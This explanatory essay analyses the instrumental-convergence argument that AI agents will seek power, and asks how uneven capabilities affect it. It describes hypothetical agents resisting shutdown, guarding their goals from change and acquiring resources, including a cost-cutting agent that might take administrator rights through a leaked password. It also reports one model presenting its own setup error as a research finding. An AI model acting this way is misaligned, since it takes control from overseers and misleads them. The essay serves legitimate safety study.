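# Instrumental convergence in AI agents with uneven capabilities

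## The power-seeking argument and the abilities it presupposes

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with a wide range of final goals share certain instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power (the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. For example, more money would help both a person who wants to see Tokyo and a person who wants to put a child through university. Researchers who worry about advanced AI likewise think that a capable AI agent, whatever it wants, will probably get more of it by staying in operation, controlling more resources and keeping others from interfering. The conclusion of the power-seeking argument is that capable AI agents will therefore seek power to an extent that endangers humanity.

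Most versions of the argument concern an agent that is good at everything. Real AI systems are far above human level at some skills and below it at others. Such a system might be able to break into a server but fail to foresee that the server's owner will object. Whether the argument still applies to it depends on which abilities the argument requires, and the classic texts are not very explicit about that.

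### Goals, utility and policies

The argument borrows its vocabulary from decision theory. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher, and so puts the agent's final goals in a form one can calculate with. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over everything the action might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

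$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

A policy (philosophers tend to say "strategy") specifies what an agent does in each situation it could face. An expected utility maximiser always follows an available policy with the highest expected utility. As Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calling an agent a maximiser leaves open what its goals are, but it is still a substantive assumption about how well the agent serves them.

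Some versions of the argument presuppose less. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts a system as planning if it behaves enough like something that chooses actions by their predicted results that we can forecast its behaviour by treating it that way. Words like "want" and "recognise" need not mean more than this when applied to an AI agent.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

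The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first detailed statement of the idea in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost all advanced AI systems would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves and to act like the rational agents of economic theory. They would protect their utility functions from modification and their internal measurement of utility from corruption. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

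The standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. It can't win while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses the same robot to illustrate other drives. The robot would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers, since that would mean less chess, and it would want money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a motive to rob banks. According to *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), the logic is simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to explain to his friends.

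Even though survival helps the robot win games, whether a maximiser protects itself depends on how much time that takes. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it at the start, and it thinks there is a 10 percent chance of being unplugged. Leaving the plug alone then has an expected utility of 900 wins. Suppose also that guarding the plug always works but takes time in which the robot could have won five games. Guarding then has an expected utility of 995 wins, so a maximiser guards the plug. If guarding takes the time of 150 wins instead, its expected utility is only 850, and the same maximiser leaves the plug alone.

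The robot must also know that it has a plug. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) said that the reasoning about self-improvement similarly requires a system with at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions. A program that models only the chessboard cannot meet even this modest requirement.

Four years after Omohundro's paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it the wording that most later authors quote. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, across many final goals and many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five such things, each with exceptions.

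| Shared instrumental goal | Why it helps | An exception Bostrom allows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal | Software that can copy itself may not care about any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | A future self with other goals will not work for the present ones | An agent may adopt a new final goal so that others will trust its promises |
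| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning makes for better decisions | An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own |
| Technological perfection | Better tools yield more from the same inputs | A tool can cost more to obtain and learn than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | Agents that lack cheap ways to gather or use resources may do better without more |

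Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one item on the list, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

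Bostrom makes two remarks that bear directly on uneven agents, but develops neither very far. He says that an agent becomes more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons as its intelligence grows, which is why the paper concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons about means and ends far better than any human. He also notes, in a parenthesis, that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain. Together, these remarks leave room for an agent that has brilliant abilities but fails to recognise its reasons to seek power.

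Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. If that is right, being very capable doesn't guarantee that an agent will want what humans want.

### From shared goals to a danger

Tarsney notes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or in Bostrom's, and that later writers used it to cover survival, resources and the other instrumental goals. Carlsmith then built the best-known full argument around power, using six premises: (1) by 2070, it will be feasible to build relevantly powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) agents that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than agents that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed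 agents will seek power in unintended ways, with high-impact results; (5) this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

For an uneven agent the important part is Carlsmith's description of the systems in question. They have three properties:

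- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that confers significant power in today's world, such as hacking, scientific research, strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** they make plans on the basis of a model of the world and carry them out in pursuit of objectives.
- **Strategic awareness:** the model they plan with represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining power over people and the environment.

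Carlsmith requires superhuman performance on only "some set of tasks", so an agent with uneven abilities can qualify. Strategic awareness is harder to combine with uneven abilities. Carlsmith's rough test for it is whether the agent's model of the world could match a human at predicting the results of actions like resisting a shutdown or getting more computing power. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, plans very well but fails this test because its model covers only the Go board. An agent that writes superb code but has only a child's idea of how a company works would be a borderline case that Carlsmith's definition does not settle.

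Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also say explicitly that the argument requires high capability only at tasks useful for gaining power. It does not need all-round ability or rest on any unified notion of general intelligence. This is a reasonable reply to critics who doubt that "general intelligence" names a single thing, but it leaves open which tasks those are and whether strength at some can make up for weakness at others.

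### Four steps

The argument that an agent will gain dangerous power because power is useful for most goals depends on four separate claims: power is useful to the agent, the agent recognises this, it pursues power, and it succeeds. Each claim assumes that the agent has different abilities.

**Usefulness** is a fact about the agent and its surroundings, whether or not the agent knows it. It depends on what the agent could do with power, since a thousand extra processors are of little use to a system that cannot program them. It also depends on what the agent would have to give up to get power. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes the claim that power would be valuable to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, yet few try to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. An agent whose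 only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be late if it stopped to gather resources first. The power-seeking argument depends on the stronger claim, that power is worth seeking even after the agent has considered what it would give up, the risks and the other things it values.

**Recognition** requires a world model, the agent's internal representation of how its surroundings work. This model must include the kind of power in question, a route to it and some idea of what it would be good for. Carlsmith observes in a February 2025 essay that even an agent with the right background knowledge can search through its possible plans and never find the one that involves taking power. Carlsmith's earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that the AI's view of its own chances of success is at least decently calibrated, but an agent with a patchy world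 model may well overrate them.

The argument also presupposes **pursuit**. The agent's planning has to steer what it does, which takes more than being able to write out a plan on request. The agent also needs persistence, the ability to keep working towards one goal over many steps. Carlsmith's 2025 essay lists this among the prerequisites as "execution coherence", and adds that the agent's concerns must reach far enough into the future for power to be useful. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. The same limit applies to Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". As Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) note in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, survival matters to the coffee-fetcher only until it has fetched the coffee. Pursuit also depends on propensity, what a system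 tends to do when it has a choice. Propensity comes in degrees, and Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that wanting some power is far from wanting enough to disempower humanity.

**Success** requires the skills that the agent's route to power depends on, such as breaking into systems, making money or persuading people, and enough of them to overcome anyone who resists. Scenarios about superintelligence often take this step for granted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes them for picturing an agent that has already achieved all its instrumental goals because it is superintelligent. We cannot assume that an agent with uneven capabilities will succeed.

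Failure at one of these steps need not affect the others. An agent that misjudges the odds can seek power that is not worth seeking. An agent can also seek power without having worked out that power is useful. Ngo and colleagues point out that many training tasks reward gathering resources, so a system might come to want resources for their own sake. An agent can also gain power without pursuing it. Bales and colleagues mention that people may hand control to capable systems because those systems are useful, as when a military lets an AI fly its drones. Finally, an attempt to gain power can do damage even if it fails.

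### The cost-cutting agent

Suppose a company rents servers from a cloud provider and tells an AI agent to cut the yearly bill as far as it can without breaking anything. The company gives the agent its billing records, its source code and control of some of the machines. The agent writes code better than any human engineer and plans superbly in familiar settings. Given a list of jobs and a set of machines, it can work out the cheapest schedule in seconds. But it is poor at modelling people and institutions. It cannot predict which manager will object to a change or how a security team will respond to an unusual login. It also often loses track of long projects, so a six-week migration tends to stall in the third week or turn into some other piece of work.

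More power would seem useful to the agent. With administrator rights over the whole fleet, it could shut down idle machines in every department without asking each owner, a task it does extremely well. Authority to negotiate with suppliers would help it much less, since it would bargain badly. If it took the administrator rights without permission, someone might switch it off, which would also end the savings. Whether taking the rights would help therefore depends partly on how the staff would react, which is what the agent is worst at predicting.

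An agent with a weak model of people may still recognise some kinds of power. When the system refuses a command, the error message names the missing permission, and the agent needs no insight into people to see how useful that permission would be. But it may never notice that the finance director's goodwill is also a kind of power in a company, or that managers could meet and decide to replace the agent. It might therefore miss some opportunities, as well as some reasons for restraint.

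Whether the agent can pursue power depends partly on how much persistence the opportunity requires. If an engineer has left an administrator's password in a configuration file, using it takes a minute and hardly any persistence. Winning over the heads of twelve departments takes most of a year, and the agent would probably lose track of the task before finishing. Even an agent able to use the password might instead request access and wait, if its training has left it inclined to ask.

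The attempt might fail because the login sets off an alarm the agent did not foresee, or it might succeed because nobody reads the logs for months. Even complete control of one company's servers is far less power than it would take to endanger humanity. The agent's skill with code might help it gain much of the rest, but its trouble with people and long projects might also stop it almost at once.

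## What uneven capability means and how uneven current systems are

Researchers have noted since at least the 1980s that computers do well at some things people find hard and badly at some things people find easy. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while low-level perception took a great deal, which became known as Moravec's paradox. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, handled complex language tasks after seeing a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

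The word "jagged" comes from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), who set management consultants realistic work tasks and gave some of them access to GPT-4. On many of the tasks, consultants with GPT-4 did better than those without it. On one that looked no harder, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The researchers called the boundary between what the model could and could not do a "jagged technological frontier", and how difficult a task seems to a person is a poor guide to which side it falls on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" for much the same thing.

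People are uneven too, since nobody is equally good at chess, surgery and consoling a friend. Morris and colleagues therefore compare AI systems with human populations. For the same reason, a capability profile (how well a system performs on each of a set of skills) counts as uneven, or jagged, only when its highs and lows differ markedly from the human pattern. By this definition, a system slightly worse than people at everything would be smooth.

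### Three things "uniform" can mean

Someone who says that AI capability is uniform might be making any of three claims:

- *Equal levels*: a single system is about equally good at everything, compared with people.
- *Correlated skills*: systems that beat other systems at one thing tend to beat them at other things.
- *Joint progress*: skills rise together over time, as developers release new systems.

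It is easy to slide from one claim to another, because most of the evidence concerns correlated skills, while the usual picture of an AI taking power assumes something closer to equal levels. Skills can be perfectly correlated even though every system is badly uneven. Here are three imaginary systems, scored in standard deviations above or below the average adult:

| System | Coding | Negotiation |
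|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| C | +3 | 0 |

Suppose the system that is best at coding is also best at negotiation, and the correlation between the two skills is exactly 1, yet each system is three standard deviations better at coding than at negotiation. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap because it compares each system only with the other systems on the same test. If every AI is poor at negotiation by human standards, that shared weakness doesn't affect the result. Conversely, if each system were equally good at both skills, and some systems were better than others, the skills would have to be correlated.

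When models improve at several skills over time, comparing models from different years can also produce a positive correlation between skills that models from the same year don't show. Suppose two models from 2023 score 40 and 50 on a coding test and 50 and 40 on a writing test, so the better coder is the worse writer. Two models from 2025 have the same trade-off, scoring 80 and 90 in coding and 90 and 80 in writing. The correlation is −1 within each year but 0.88 across all four models, because the later models are better at both skills.

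### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to put a number on how far a system is from equal levels. For each task *i*, they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The result is a z-score. They then clip it at a limit *C*, for example 3, so that one wildly superhuman skill doesn't swamp everything else:

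$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all *N* tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

It runs from 0, for a system that stands equally far above or below people on every task, up to *C*.

Their worked example compares two of Google's models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.20 on the competition, where the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so its z-score is 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41 percent, where the human average is 64.2 and the standard deviation is 22.8, so its z-score is −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is about 0.49. Each lies about 1.50 from that mean, so the jaggedness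 index is about 1.50.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The later model is better at both and also smoother, because its weaker skill improved more.

Two tasks are enough to illustrate the method but not to measure either model, and Morris and colleagues leave real measurements to future work. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two task scores. It also depends heavily on which tasks are included. If we scored Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine mathematics tests like this one and a single puzzle test, its index would fall to about 0.90, roughly the same as its successor's, even though the model had not changed.

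The two z-scores also use different comparison groups. The mathematics score compares the model with people who enter a selective competition, and the puzzle score compares it with people in general. Both models would probably reach the ceiling of 3 in mathematics if they were compared with ordinary adults, and the indices would then be about 2.01 and 1.26. Once a skill reaches the ceiling, further improvement leaves the index unchanged. This makes the index less useful for the power-seeking argument, because an agent's most extreme strengths may be what makes it dangerous.

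We also can't tell from a single number which skills are strong. Suppose an agent scores +3 at programming and scheduling and −1 at predicting people and finishing long projects. Its index is 2. An agent with the opposite profile, persuasive and persistent but unable to program, also has an index of 2, yet the two would have very different routes to power. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to raise some risks and lower others. A system with superhuman coding and little grasp of context might pursue a narrow objective without foreseeing the consequences. But a specialist might also be unable to carry out plans that span many domains, and so keep depending on people. We need the whole profile to tell these cases apart.

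*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) gives a fuller profile. It covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard classification of human cognitive skills, and awards full marks for matching a well-educated adult. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57 percent overall, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Because the marks stop at the adult level, the profile shows how far a system falls below that level but not how far it exceeds it.

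### Weak spots that nobody can see

A profile gives each skill one score, which hides any unevenness within the skill. An agent might configure one database perfectly and break another that looks almost the same. The economist Joshua Gans models this kind of local unreliability. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places tasks along a line and supposes that the system knows the right answer only at scattered points. For everything in between, it has to interpolate. The right answers wander at random between the known points, so the system's guesses get worse as it moves away from them. For a task *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

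$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, and its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the system's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with spans that alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into a system's gaps more often than the average gap would suggest. When the known points are placed entirely at random, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is on average twice as long as the average gap.

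Adding knowledge shortens every gap but does not change this ratio. With twice as many pylons, the spans are 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80 percent of the time on the longer ones. This assumes that new knowledge is spread as unevenly as the old. If developers looked for the weak spots and trained on them, the spans would become more even as well as shorter.

In Gans's model, the harm arises because users can't see where the system's gaps are. If they could, they would use the system where it is reliable and do the rest themselves. Gans models people deciding whether to rely on an AI, but an agent choosing between its own plans has a similar problem. If it can't tell which steps it would botch, it may attempt a plan it would have avoided had it known its own abilities better.

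### Does strength at one thing predict strength at another?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain this. Researchers now run the same analysis on AI models, looking for the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. The more strongly scores on different tests correlate, the more of the variation this general factor explains. In humans it typically explains 40 to 60 percent.

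The general factor's share of the variance is higher for language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that it accounts for 65.6 percent, according to the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for ten widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90 percent for five benchmarks of general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. *AGC-Bench* (2026) also reports a single factor behind six creative domains, and the factor remains after controlling for reasoning ability.

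| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |

Some of this correlation reflects joint progress, since a pool of models from several years will show a general factor if later models are simply better at everything. To check this, Krakauer fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyses only how far each model falls above or below the line. The general factor then explains 77 percent of the variance instead of 90, so most of the correlation remains among models of similar age. The trend lines do show joint progress, but at very different speeds, with scores rising by 9 points a year on the general-knowledge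 benchmark and by 34 on competition mathematics. Part of that difference is probably because models have less room to improve on a test where they already do well.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, its share falls from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on. The later group contains only four models, so this is weak evidence at best. Krakauer also sees evidence of specialisation in the correlations that remain between benchmarks once the general factor is removed, which are mostly negative and average −0.24. But removing a factor on which five tests weigh about equally forces the average remaining correlation to about −0.25, whether or not any model specialises. The pattern of which benchmarks go together (mathematics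 with science, arithmetic with programming) is more informative than the fact that most of the correlations are negative.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, is also a good summary only as far as the benchmarks rank models alike. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks the index down by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a slightly higher overall score of 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but still places it behind GPT-6 Astra, which shares first place with Claude Opus 5.5. The best models therefore have similar overall scores but differ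 more in particular fields.

The strongest evidence against correlated skills comes from ReLE, a Chinese-language evaluation system. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, tested 304 models on 22 dimensions of ability and calculated an "anisotropy index", which is 1 minus the average correlation between dimensions:

$$I = 1-\bar\rho = 0.74$$

The average correlation is therefore only 0.26, so a model's score on one dimension only weakly predicts its score on another. To compare this with the factor studies, we can convert it to the share of variance explained by a general factor. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at $\bar\rho$, that share is $(1+(K-1)\bar\rho)/K$, or about 29 percent for ReLE's 22 tests. With five tests and the same average correlation, it would be about 41 percent, so the number of tests explains only a small part of the gap between ReLE's 29 percent and Krakauer's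 90 percent.

The choice of tests probably matters more. Standard benchmarks overlap in content, and developers optimise for all of them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75 percent figure as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. ReLE covers law, medicine, finance and tool use, and a fifth of its questions come from private industry cases. Fang and colleagues report that 41 percent of the models do well on popular benchmarks but badly on ReLE's specialist tasks.

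Some of the unevenness in ReLE's results may have little to do with ability. In tool use, specialised agent models average 74.8 and commercial models 62.4. Fang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to format: the specialised models had trained on the exact way the test expects a model to call a tool, while the general models lost marks for wordiness or for refusing to use the required format. The rankings are also steadier than the average correlation of 0.26 suggests. When the researchers change the weights on different abilities, a model's rank shifts by at most 11.4 places on average. That is less than 4 percent of a table of 304 models, though the researchers call it severe instability.

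On balance, models that score well on one standard academic benchmark tend to score well on others, but this pattern is much weaker across professional and practical work. Neither result shows how large the gaps between skills are within a single model. The factor studies also leave out much of what an agent would need to gain power. None of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests persuasion or work on a project that lasts for weeks, so a high general factor is no reason to think that a model that programs very well is also good at those.

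Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that being good at many things does not require one underlying intelligence. They point out that models that score higher on ARC-AGI puzzles do not reliably rank higher when people compare the models' answers. Spearman's critics made a similar point about humans a century ago, arguing that tests that draw on overlapping sets of small abilities will correlate even if no general ability lies behind them.

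### What the best systems of late 2026 can and cannot do

Current AI systems are very capable in their strongest areas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. It also scores 99.9 percent on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skill.

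The same model does much worse at ordinary office work. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit for the models it was testing so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The systems were generally better at well-defined jobs like coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones that called for judgment.

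Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A score of 65 percent in the October results doesn't mean that a model can do 65 percent of the job, since it may have met the easier requirements and failed those that matter most. But Epoch also removes tasks once models can do them, which makes the remaining weaknesses look larger than they are across the whole job. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

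Other testers also found GPT-6.2 Astra uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks the model first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but rates it as bad at software engineering. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a wider gap in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, crediting the model with solving extremely hard problems but complaining that it struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a user's judgment rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the weakness at open-ended tasks that Epoch found.

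The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations, audio work and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes it as more realistic than GDPval, a similar benchmark with tasks invented by experts. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November.

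The rise came from both better models and the stronger supporting software used in the mid-2026 runs. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the agents could operate more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent reviewed the work like a demanding client so that the first could revise it. A system's capability profile therefore depends on its tools as well as its model.

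An agent with an automation rate of 41 percent can still be very good at most of the skills involved, because a project fails if any essential part of it is poor. Suppose a project needs five skills and the agent's work is good enough on each 84 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the whole project succeeds 42 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the original 2.5 percent corresponds to about 48 percent per skill. An agent's weakest skills therefore have a large effect on all-or-nothing measures like this one. A plan to gain power may well have the same structure, but it would draw on different skills, so being bad at animation would hardly matter.

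The most detailed account of a single system is *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), by Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to the model. Mollick judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. From one prompt, it worked out how to control a small illuminated keyboard that has no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a demonstration that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had made it. Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

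The weaknesses were in taste and judgment. Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form people would enjoy. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't identify any of them unprompted. Mollick is unsure how much of this was due to the model and how much to vague instructions. Still, failing to identify such problems is a different kind of weakness from GPT-3's arithmetic errors, and tests with a single right answer are unlikely to detect it. Other tests measure how well models predict the effects of their actions and how long they can stay on a task.

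### Who assumes that capability is uniform

The clearest example is a chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay that predicted human-level AI by about 2027. The chart plots the growth of effective computing power and labels GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, with an automated AI researcher further up the curve. A school grade can summarize a child's abilities because children's skills develop more or less together, so the labels imply that a model's skills are also at similar levels and improve together. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that GPT-4 is uneven but attributes most of its weaknesses to fixable limits on how people use it. The chart cannot represent a system that does research mathematics but misreads its own failed experiment.

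Worry about AI takeover doesn't depend on assuming that AI will reach human level in every skill at once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers human extinction very likely if governments do not step in, yet MIRI's *The Problem* advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI at all. MIRI expects weak AIs to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong AIs to fall well outside the human range. Its argument about extinction concerns artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

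That definition allows for a very uneven system, as long as its worst skill is still far better than a human's. It rules out any weakness that people could rely on. The jaggedness index doesn't show whether a system has such a weakness. An agent that scored +0.5 at one skill and +3 at another would have an index of 1.25, higher than Gemini 3 Pro's in the worked example, but it would still outdo the average person at both.

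## What the power-seeking theorems prove about ideal agents

It is much easier to prove things about an agent with no weak spots than about an uneven one, and the main theorems on power-seeking concern agents that always choose the best available option given their goals. Such an agent can't overlook useful power or forget to pursue it, so the theorems address only the first of the four steps, whether power is useful, and assume recognition and pursuit.

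### Power in a Markov decision process

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known of these theorems. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it). A Markov decision process moves forward in steps and has four parts:

- a set of **states** the world can be in;
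- a set of **actions** the agent can take;
- a **transition rule**, which gives the probability of each next state, based only on the current state and the agent's action;
- a **reward function**, which gives each state a number.

A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

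Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an optimal policy earns from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

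The formula measures a state's power by the reward the best possible policy would get from there, whether or not a particular agent could find that policy.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent at a junction can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut itself down. Each room has an entrance that leads to an upper state and a lower state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but if it visits the upper state, it has to return to the lower one on the next step. It can't return to the junction or leave the shutdown state.

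Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down has only one possible future, with an expected reward of 1/2 per step, so its power is 1/2. An agent in the lower state of the right-hand room can settle in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the agent's power is 2/3. An agent in the lower state of the left-hand room can collect the upper state's reward only every other step. Its power is $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

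### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on the distribution we draw the rewards from. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. To avoid this dependence, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, list every way of permuting its rewards among the states, and count how many of the permuted versions favour each of two options. An option is better for "most" reward functions if at least as many permuted versions favour it as favour the other, no matter which reward function they start with.

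Suppose two of the eight states in the two-room example have a reward of 1 and the others have 0. Of the 28 ways to place the rewards, an agent with γ = 0.9 does best by going right in 10, going left in 8 and shutting down in 7, while left and right tie in the other 3. Going right is best more often than the alternatives because the agent can stay in either inner state of that room. If both upper states have a reward, for instance, the agent goes right, where it can collect the reward at every step. But 10 out of 28 is not a majority. "Most" compares two options, so the option that is best more often may still be the wrong choice for more than half of all reward functions.

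The proof pairs reward functions to show that at least as many favour going right as going left. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better, because the agent can do everything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right.

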